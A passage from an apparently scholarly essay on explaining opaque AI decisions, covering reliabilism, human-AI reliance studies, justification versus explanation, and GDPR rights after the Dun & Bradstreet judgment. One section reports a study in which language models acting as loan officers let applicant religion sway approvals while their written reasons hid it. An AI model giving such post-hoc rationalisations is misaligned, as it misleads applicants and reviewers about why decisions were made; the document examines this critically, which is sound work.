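He is right about that, but ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Asthma patients also survived in the records that developers hold back for testing, so the pattern that made the network dangerous would have improved its score. A trial could have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after some asthma patients had gone without intensive care. Looking at what the network had learned would be safer.

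Another difficulty is that the toy bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can measure its model's accuracy only on the people it approved. To test the refusals, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects. A bank could do this, and anyone who defends its model on London's grounds should want it to.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) questions the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed model can go out of date. In the paper's example, an algorithm learns to diagnose severe cancer in doubtful cases from a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still treats the district as dangerous, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed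 anyone. Such overtreatment is hard to spot, because a patient who never needed the operation looks like one whom it cured. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. London could agree, since he asks for trials and continuing audits, but one good test before launch is not enough.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the view a general basis in reliabilism, the theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They call its application to computers computational reliabilism. Suppose a hospital uses a system called dose-AI to calculate chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, doctors are justified in believing that its dose is right, even if nobody can explain how it arrived at that dose. They also have more reason to trust its next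 result than they would if its past successes had been luck.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't replace tested accuracy as a reason to trust a model. Suppose a second program shows a doctor which features of a mole led the first program to diagnose melanoma. She can't follow the second program's workings either, so she needs a reason to trust it too. This is a good argument against relying on an untested explanation. It has less force against a model simple enough to work through by hand, such as the toy credit model, because that needs no second program to explain it.

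They list four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable, which Durán and Formanek had proposed for computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Developers draw on methods of design and coding that have worked before, and avoid those that have failed.
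- *Expert knowledge.* People who know the field judge the system and its results.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms*, reorganises the list under three headings: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the relevant communities. He uses an example to show that performance alone is insufficient. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán still counts the system as unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the relevant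 sciences supports reading it from a face.

This makes the theory much more plausible, but it also restores part of the demand for explanation. An expert can reject Wu and Zhang's system without looking inside it because everybody knows that its only input is a face. If a bank's network takes 400 input variables, an expert can't judge whether it relies on sensible evidence without knowing which variables it relies on, and perhaps how it combines them. Durán and Jongsma allow that transparency may be one indicator of reliability among others. At one point they even call it necessary, which, as Véliz and colleagues point out, is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliability doesn't require it.

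Durán and Jongsma also acknowledge that a justified belief about a diagnosis doesn't settle what to do about it. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, doctors who all put safety first will still disagree about treatment. Some will give antibiotics at once, and others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system may settle questions of value without anyone noticing. A system that recommends chemotherapy, for example, may have weighed a longer life against pain in a way the patient would reject. Durán and Jongsma think the problem is a lack of choice, and that the system should offer several treatments, with doctors or the system explaining the risks. That would help a good deal, though a patient who relied on the system's ranking of the treatments could still be deferring to values she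 doesn't share.

### Discrimination without interpretation

Krishnan doubts the usefulness of the word "interpretability" and recommends pursuing the goals that people want interpretability to serve. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes how she deals with these goals. For justification, she also appeals to reliabilism. For non-discrimination, she says that people can find bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed, and that developers can reduce it with techniques that don't require anyone to understand the model.

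The toy bank example supports her view on discrimination. The unit h2 penalises recent movers without reference to ethnic group or nationality, so somebody could read the whole model and see nothing wrong. But a regulator who compared approval rates might discover that the bank was refusing immigrants far more often than other applicants with similar finances.

But the regulator has to think of comparing those groups and needs data on who belongs to them. The comparison also doesn't show what causes the gap. Knowing about h2 would show the bank what to change and let the regulator ask whether address history predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect. So Krishnan seems right that detecting discrimination often doesn't require interpretation, but correcting it or judging whether it is justified may.

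Krishnan also suggests that when a person's judgement conflicts with the model's, it is enough to know which features the model used. Buijsman thinks this is where the accuracy view goes wrong.

### Accurate advice, inaccurate decisions

In high-stakes settings, a model usually advises a person who makes the final decision. The model's accuracy then carries over to the decisions only if that person follows good advice and overrules bad advice. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote counts opacity as a problem in medicine partly because it may prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together.

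Buijsman supports his argument with experiments that mostly date from 2019 to 2024 and so used older systems. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They first answered alone, and could change their answers after seeing the output of a system that was 86 percent accurate. They earned extra money for correct answers. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5 percent of the time without the system and 53.9 percent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

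He concludes that accurate advice made no difference because people didn't follow it. But if the participants' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, switching to its answer in a random 28 percent of disagreements should have raised their accuracy to about 64 percent, so their reluctance to switch can explain a small gain but not a loss. Either they tended to switch when the advice was wrong, or the system was less accurate than usual on the reviews they saw. The study is still evidence that a model's accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of its users, but it doesn't show that they would have done well by trusting it a little more.

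Telling people how accurate a model is has less effect on how often they agree with it than one might expect. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments in which laypeople could revise their predictions after seeing a model's. By Buijsman's account, participants who were told that the model was 95 percent accurate agreed with it 81 percent of the time, and those who were told 60 percent still agreed 75 percent of the time. Agreement was also around 75 percent after feedback that the model had been right in 55 percent of cases, and rose to 85 to 90 percent after feedback that it had always been right. These figures measure only agreement, so they show that participants' trust was poorly calibrated but not how many mistakes this caused.

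Better advice can also lead people to put in less effort. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75 percent accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones when the system was weak, but worse when it was strong.

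Buijsman also cites a study of 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Those who used it did better than unaided colleagues at inventing products. But on business problems where the model lacked the relevant context, their answers were 23 percent worse, and a short training session in using GPT-4 made the decline larger.

These findings show that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they don't show that opacity was to blame. Dell'Acqua compared a stronger system with a weaker one, and recruiters using the stronger system might have become inattentive even if they had fully understood it.

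*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People often did better with AI help than without it, so an opaque model may well be better than none. But on average, a person and a model together did not beat the better of the two working alone, and on prediction tasks they did worse. Where the model is the better of the two, the human is lowering the accuracy. Someone who cares only about outcomes could then propose removing the human, and Buijsman would need reasons other than outcomes for keeping a person involved, such as the self-advocacy and legitimacy that Vredenburgh and Lazar defend.

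Ferrario and colleagues offer reliabilists a way to accept the experiments. They propose judging the reliability of the human and the model together. Let *L* stand for the error over a set of cases. The pair achieves what they call complementarity when

*L*(pair) < min(*L*(human), *L*(model)).

A doctor and a model are complementary if they make fewer errors together than either makes alone. If the doctor is wrong in 20 percent of cases and the model in 14 percent, the pair has to be wrong in fewer than 14 percent. A record of such results is evidence that the pair is reliable, though not proof, because two poor judges can do slightly better together and still be poor. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability either, since nobody can improve on a model that never errs. Supporters of this approach also want evidence about training, monitoring and how the pair performs for different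 groups of people. On their view, a hospital should test how well its doctors perform with the model under working conditions, and add explanations if these improve the results.

### Do explanations improve reliance?

So far, explanations have a mixed record. The meta-analysis found that they did not reliably help a person and a model working together do better than either alone. Buijsman accepts that showing people which input variables mattered most, or how a different input would have changed the output, has produced little or no improvement. But he points out that these explanations also failed to help people predict what the model would do. He infers that they gave people little understanding, and that we therefore can't learn from these studies what real understanding would achieve.

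That defence doesn't work for every study. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people shown a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they did not follow it more closely and were worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

In other studies, explanations reduced over-reliance. Buijsman cites two in which the explanations were designed to make a particular answer easier to check. In another, by Spatola (2024), participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

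The latest experiments suggest that explanations may persuade people to follow advice without helping them tell whether it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations alongside AI advice that drew on several types of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

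*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the system less. These are correlations, so looking at the evidence may have made people sceptical, or people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at it.

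Telling people how accurate a model is can be more useful than giving them an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. Participants who were told the model's accuracy were better at recognising when to trust its judgement over their own than those who saw heatmaps highlighting the words that influenced the model.

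The most plausible reading is that people make better use of advice when they can check it, and an account of how the model works often doesn't let them. A doctor may gain more from seeing the suspicious spot on a scan than from learning how a network found it. This weakens Buijsman's first argument, at least for the explanations available so far. An institution that wants better decisions should test whether an explanation improves them before paying for it.

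Buijsman also argues that a model's score at launch doesn't show how easily people will be able to correct its mistakes. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anybody could guess the cause from the colour and shape. Subtler mistakes are harder to trace from outputs alone, and a developer who can't find the cause may retrain the model without knowing whether the fault will return. People affected by a decision have a similar difficulty if the facts on file are right but the reasoning is wrong. This is a better reason for wanting explanations, but it mostly concerns what developers and reviewers need after something has gone wrong. Buijsman admits that a targeted fix is often hard to make even with a diagnosis.

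### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman's own conclusion is less strict than his title suggests. If an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these problems, he says, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. He thinks the final decision should be explainable, and that an opaque model can contribute to it if deployers give the model the right role. He offers three examples:

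- *Sepsis.* A system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, but doesn't say whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor decides from the test results and can explain her decision by citing them.
- *Breast cancer screening.* In a Swedish study, one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the woman went for more tests. The arrangement saved work and improved the detection of cancers.
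- *Insurance.* A model pays claims automatically when their score is high enough. An employee examines every other claim without AI assistance and can give reasons for any rejection.

There is some evidence that combining independent human and AI judgements also improves accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports this result, drawing on earlier experiments with hotel, beer and book reviews.

This is a real answer for the person whose insurance claim fails, because an employee reviewed her claim, rejected it, and can tell her why. The toy bank could do the same by letting its network approve loans and sending the remaining applicants to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. The applicant with the wrong address history would then get her reasons from the officer.

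Still, if the network approved someone whose finances were no better than hers, the officer could say why he refused her, but not why the other applicant was never referred to him. In the screening example, a woman whom only the AI flagged can learn what the later tests found, but not why it flagged her. The doctor who explains a sepsis diagnosis by citing test results may not know why the system never suggested some other test. In each case, the model's influence on who gets attention remains unexplained.

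The proposal also loses some of the accuracy that London wanted to protect. If the network judges doubtful applicants better than loan officers do, the bank loses that advantage in the hardest decisions. Buijsman would reply that applicants who are refused a loan need reasons more than those who get one.

His proposal changes the first premise of the black-box objection, so that the model no longer makes or largely settles the decision that people want explained. It neither abandons nor refutes the objection, which still applies to models that do settle such decisions. Similarly, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments in medicine, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

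## The case for asking for justification instead of explanation

Tests can show that a model predicts well, but an accurate model may still treat people unfairly. Even if the toy bank proved that its network was good at picking out bad borrowers, its customers could ask why having moved house should count against them. Some philosophers and lawyers think that people who ask for an explanation really want this kind of justification, and that a deployer can give it without understanding how its model works.

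In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act and helps to make it right. They give the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

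### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues argue that an explanation of a decision should supply motivating reasons, but that nobody can readily find such reasons in complex models, and that the popular post hoc explanation tools offer only rationalisations. A justification, they say, needs only normative reasons, which people can work out by moral argument. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

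In Babic and colleagues' main example, an algorithm ranks patients who need a kidney, and a patient called Tom wants to know why he is so far down the list. They would assess his place by asking how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They would also consider moral limits, such as a rule that race must never count. In an extreme version, the first 50 places go to White patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the next 50 to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom is Black and is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify his place, and they can reach this verdict without knowing anything about how the algorithm works.

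They use another example to show that understanding a system isn't enough for trusting it. A hypothetical algorithm for allocating organs is simple, open and otherwise fair, but it cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. That is true, but the example also shows why people want explanations. Patients can object to the rule about cars only because they can see it, and they might never find it in a deep network.

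The analogy with appeal courts is more persuasive. An American appeals judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She reviews the reasons in his written opinion and doesn't ask what moved him, even if he used to be a prosecutor and tends to believe the police. Judges may not know their own motives, and more than one line of legal argument can lead to the same result. Babic and colleagues think we should review a model's decisions the same way.

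### Decisions and deciders

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, had already argued that we should require explanations of decisions, not of whoever makes them. He expects his daughter to say why she hit her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. He thinks demanding that AI be "explicable" in general is as misguided as demanding it of children. A bank's fraud detector can block a card without giving reasons, since the customer can confirm the payment, but a refused loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine refused it.

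Babic and colleagues present their view as a way of doing what Robbins suggests, but Robbins reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks nobody should use machine learning for a decision that requires an explanation. He also wants to know the considerations that actually contributed to the decision, so a good reason found afterwards is not enough. Suppose an algorithm correctly labels a man a dangerous criminal, but does so because of his race. A judge who learns this should reject the label even though it is correct. Similarly, a chess player who picks a move because it makes the board look balanced may find the best move, but nobody should rely on his advice for the next one.

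This matters more for models than for individual acts, because a deployer applies the same model to thousands of people, and a justification that happens to fit one applicant may not fit the next.

Robbins adds that explainable machine learning involves a catch-22. To judge a model's reasons, a loan officer must already know which considerations are acceptable, but then the bank could write them into an ordinary program. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to admit students on college grades and test scores alone, and still need a model to find the best way to combine them. They are right, but approving the list of inputs isn't enough, because a network with many inputs may combine acceptable facts to infer an unacceptable one, such as an applicant's origin from her postcode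 and spending.

### What a justification would contain

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) applies the idea to credit scoring. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Technical explanations concern discovery. When he and his colleagues showed lawyers such explanations, which were passages that a tool had highlighted as important, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them. He expects a borrower to find a list of numerical weights no more useful.

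A bank should instead set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and connect them to its decision with an argument the borrower can follow and challenge. Górski compares the bank to a Polish court that has heard an expert witness. The court usually agrees with the expert, but it can't simply write in its judgment that an expert has decided. Similarly, a bank that buys a score from an agency shouldn't just cite the score.

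Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation tools, but warns that the models can invent facts. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justification at all, because they think people have to do the moral reasoning. Górski's proposal also weakens the contrast in his title, since the drafting system would still need a technical explanation to work from.

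Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want deployers to tell people the goals and values behind a system as well as how it works. They argue that this would help people decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and whether to object to their own result or to the whole system. They also expect it to push developers to think about what they might have to defend. They say a good justification states values, presents more than one point of view, invites disagreement, and suits the relationship between the institution and the reader.

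Kolářová and Schmude illustrate this with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use for rating jobseekers' chances of finding work. One of their two sample sheets asks whether a wrong rating could harm jobseekers, and gives arguments on both sides. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the design. A jobseeker could learn from the second sheet what the agency intended, but not whether the system worked as intended, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet that covers this. They have not tested the sheets on jobseekers. They cite a 2019 project in which people helped choose the priorities of a system for distributing donated food, and became more willing to accept decisions that went against them. But willingness to accept a decision is weak evidence that it was right, because a well-written sheet might also win acceptance for a bad system.

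### May the bank charge newcomers?

The toy credit model deducts 4 points for each year short of five that an applicant has lived at her address, so someone who has just arrived in the country loses 20 points. If she has no debts, she needs an income of 38,000 euros to get a loan, while a settled applicant with no debts needs 18,000. Asking for justification adds the question of whether the bank may fairly deduct so many points from newcomers, which the formula doesn't settle.

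The answer depends partly on facts about borrowers. Suppose that half of the people who have moved recently are immigrants, compared with a tenth of settled people, and that incomes and debts are similar in all groups. The invented default rates below show three situations the bank might be in:

| What predicts default | Locals, moved recently | Locals, settled | Immigrants, moved recently | Immigrants, settled |
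|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, for everyone | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Origin only | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Moving, for locals only | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In every row, people who have moved recently default more often overall than settled people. A network without data on where applicants come from would therefore learn to penalise a short time at an address in all three situations, and h2 could look exactly the same in each.

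If moving predicts default for everyone, the bank's reason for the penalty applies to the newcomer herself. The bank would still have to defend the size of the penalty and say why it doesn't use something less burdensome, such as her record of paying rent. If only origin predicts default, time at an address is a proxy for origin, and the bank is in effect penalizing people for being immigrants, while also penalizing any locals who have moved. If moving predicts default only for locals, immigrants who repay as well as anyone are penalized for other people's defaults.

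The closest real evidence concerns length of credit history rather than time at an address. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) linked the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic data and found that length of credit history predicted default but also partly stood in for age. Recent immigrants had somewhat lower scores than their repayment warranted, apparently because their short histories made them look like young people, who repay less reliably. This roughly matches the situation in the table's last row.

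Newer data also suggest that lenders underrate immigrants. *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) studied American credit records from 2000 to 2024. Immigrants entered the credit system with scores 20 to 35 points higher than other people's on average, and they fell behind on payments less often. Yet their credit card limits took up to a decade to catch up. Cookson and colleagues think short credit histories may be the cause, but they were still testing this.

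The Federal Reserve's staff also tried re-estimating their model so that length of credit history could no longer stand in for age. Older people's scores rose, but the scores of young people and recent immigrants fell, even though immigrants' scores were already too low for how well they repaid. Knowing more about how the model works wouldn't settle which group should be worse off. Somebody has to make that choice and defend it, so the case for asking for justification is strongest here.

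But the staff knew they had a choice to make only because they had built the model and could trace the changes to one variable. A bank that doesn't know its network penalises recent movers won't know to justify the penalty.

### Justifications made up afterwards

The main objection is that people can invent a good justification for a decision made on bad grounds. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found something close to this in language models. They had seven models from 2025 and earlier act as loan officers, changed one attribute of an application at a time, and compared the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its written reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by good credit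 in the approved one, and did not give religion as a factor in either.

Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision, religion appeared among the model's stated reasons only 12.4 percent of the time. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, approved formally written applications 4.4 percentage points more often.

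Anyone who received one of these answers would have found the reasons acceptable, and a reviewer who looked only at stated reasons might have upheld both, because there are decent reasons both to approve and to refuse a borderline applicant. A good reason to refuse her doesn't show that the bank acted on that reason or would refuse someone else in the same position.

Courts sometimes look behind stated reasons too. In the Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government had to defend its decision to ask about citizenship in the census. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) says the Court held that the official rationale was unlawful because it was contrived, even though it was reasonable and reasonably explained. Chief Justice Roberts, quoted in Courthouse News, wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". He added that courts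 should rarely review such an extensive record.

Babic and colleagues accept that their analogy has exceptions, such as a judge who took a bribe. They also accept that a decision-maker can give a false justification, but they reply that having to give a justification is still a check on power, because it commits the decision-maker to a claim that others can examine. If a hospital says that it treated the sickest patients first, outsiders can ask whether it did, and whether it should have. Babic and colleagues add that the more an account misleads, the worse it is as a justification.

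This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that justifications are worthless, but it doesn't show that deployers can do without explanations, because examining the claim often means finding out what the decisions depended on. In one of Babic and colleagues' examples, the hospital's policy leads it to refuse Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy might be justified if the White patients are sicker, but not if the hospital is failing to recognise illness in Black patients, so somebody has to find out which it is. They also consider whether Tom's place in the queue might be acceptable if a lottery had produced it. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10^29 attempts, so Tom could tell from the list alone that it almost certainly hadn't come from one. With a milder imbalance, he couldn't tell bad luck from discrimination without knowing how the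 hospital had made the list.

The same goes for a rule that race must never count, whatever the consequences. A hospital can't show that it follows this rule by giving other good reasons for its decisions. Kolářová and Schmude concede that a deployer could tune justifications to satisfy readers while the system discriminates, and that people also need explanations.

Responsibility raises a related problem. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the best way to ensure someone can properly answer for an AI-supported decision is often to have the system give its reasons. A loan officer who writes a justification after the network has refused an applicant can defend the refusal, but she doesn't know whether her reasons are the ones it was based on.

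Defenders of justification can still say that none of this requires looking inside a model. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion just by varying the applications. The toy bank could likewise explain why it refused its applicant by rerunning her file with a longer address history, without any account of h2. However, testers using this method find only the influences they think to test. Arcuschin and colleagues widened the search by having another language model suggest attributes, but they would still have missed any influence that neither people nor the language model suggested.

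## What the law requires to be explained

The toy bank could find out why it refused its applicant by rerunning her file with a longer address history. Whether the law requires the bank to tell her depends on where she lives and, in Europe, partly on how much of the decision the bank left to the model.

### The GDPR and the missing word

In the European Union, the duty to explain comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018. It places this duty on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. In lending, the controller is usually the deployer.

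Article 22 forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

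When a controller collects data from someone, Article 13 requires it to tell her whether it makes automated decisions of this kind. If it does, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her how the processing may affect her. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from elsewhere, and Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for this information.

None of these articles uses the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital doesn't create duties of its own.

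Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started a long dispute in 2016 when they argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an explanation would have to show at least how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for instance whether belonging to a minority makes an applicant less likely to get a loan.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a particular decision, only to information about how the system works in general. Controllers have to give the Article 13 information when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain, so it can only be about the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, including a reference to "envisaged" consequences, so they read it the same way. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an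 explanation in the binding text, but the final version kept it only in a recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that these two kinds of explanation are hard to keep apart. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so anyone who understands how it works and knows what data it had can work out why it reached a particular result. They proposed that information is meaningful if it helps someone use her rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

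The toy model supports them, because its one-sentence rule and the applicant's file together explain her refusal completely. A general description of a deep network would usually be too rough to explain a decision this way. The argument from timing is also weak for Article 15, which people can use after a decision. The drafting history was the sceptics' best evidence, and it kept the question open for years. As late as 2025, Jacopo Dirutigliano and Davide Baldini's *The Right to Explanation*, which shares its title with Vredenburgh's article, described Articles 13 to 15 as giving people mainly a right to information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

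Even scholars who accepted the right often doubted that it would achieve much. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports the common complaint that many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules, because Article 22 covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer considers the score before signing the refusal, the bank can argue that the article doesn't apply.

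### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness, had found her financial standing too weak.

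CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in her score. The company had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that what it had told her was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

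CK had won, but she still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already complied, although the company had provided no further information since the ruling. CK then sued the city.

The Viennese court noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, even though the profiling that the phone company relied on had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that the right to an account of the profiling would be useless if a company could send people one that didn't match what it had actually done.

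It therefore appointed an expert to say what information CK needed. This included the personal data used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The toy bank, for example, would have to say that it treats all address histories of five years or more alike. The expert also wanted her to see a list of the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after her own. She could have used these to test whether the formula was the one the company used.

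The Viennese court referred the matter to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in 2022, where it waited for the judgment in a dispute over the German credit agency SCHUFA. Many companies buy scores instead of calculating them. The agency can then say that it only supplied a number and made no decision, while the company that made the decision can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the number. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. This is why CK could seek an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although she had never tried to sign a contract with it.

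In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them (paragraph 57). Its main argument resembles Selbst and Powles's. The GDPR lets people comment on and contest an automated decision, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also relied on Recital 71, which the sceptics had set aside as non-binding.

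The explanation has to cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The judges held that a controller doesn't meet this duty by giving only a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is short and clear enough (paragraph 59). The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used, and the controller can't escape the duty by saying that its system is too complex (paragraph 61).

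The Court then suggested a simpler option, a counterfactual explanation. For profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). As for the score that contradicted the refusal, CK was entitled to see the profile that the phone company had actually received, and Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why the two results differed as part of explaining its logic. The Court left the case to the Viennese judges, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

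### What the judgment leaves open

The words "actually applied" set a strict standard. A bank could not safely follow Vredenburgh's suggestion of making decisions with a complex model and explaining them with a simpler rule, because wherever the two gave different results, the bank would be describing principles it hadn't applied.

The rule about complexity is demanding too. The judges did not say what should happen if a controller cannot find out which principles its own network applies. Read strictly, paragraph 61 means that the controller may not use the network for fully automated decisions. On that reading, the black-box objection is already law for those decisions in the European Union.

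Paragraph 62 suggests that it may be enough to explain one result with a counterfactual. Someone can find a counterfactual by changing the data and watching the result, without knowing the principles that connect them. But the same judgment also requires an explanation of those principles, so national courts will have to decide which matters more. A controller with a deep network will naturally prefer to give a counterfactual, because it is easier.

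A true counterfactual may also be less useful than it seems. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account whose bank tells her that she would have got the loan with 14,000. She earns a little more, saves for two years and applies again, assuming that a balance above 14,000 would work as well and that being two years older makes no difference. If the bank's model is complex, either assumption may be false, and she cannot find out. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides the explanation should also state the limits within which it holds. Paragraph 62 does not require this, although a court that gave weight to the word "meaningful" might.

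A counterfactual about income would also leave the toy bank's applicant unaware of the mistake in her address history. The GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of her data and to have errors corrected, and paragraph 61 entitles her to know which data the bank used. She could use these rights to find the mistake, but she would have to combine the information herself.

The judgment requires the bank to explain the reasons that led to its decision, but not to defend its rule. A bank that clearly explains how it penalises people who have moved recently has met this duty, even if it never says why moving house should count against anyone. Someone who thinks the penalty is unfair has to challenge it under a different law, such as discrimination law.

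### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet originally relied on secrecy as its defence. Austria's data protection act supported this, because it generally excluded access that would endanger a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Trade secrets can limit what a controller has to disclose, since the right to data protection is not absolute and Recital 63 names them, but they can't justify refusing a person all information. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or to a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

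This deals fairly well with the kind of opacity that Burrell attributed to deliberate concealment, because someone independent can look and the company no longer decides alone what counts as a secret. A judge could also use the expert's list of other people's scores to check whether the company's explanation is true, even if CK is never allowed to see the list.

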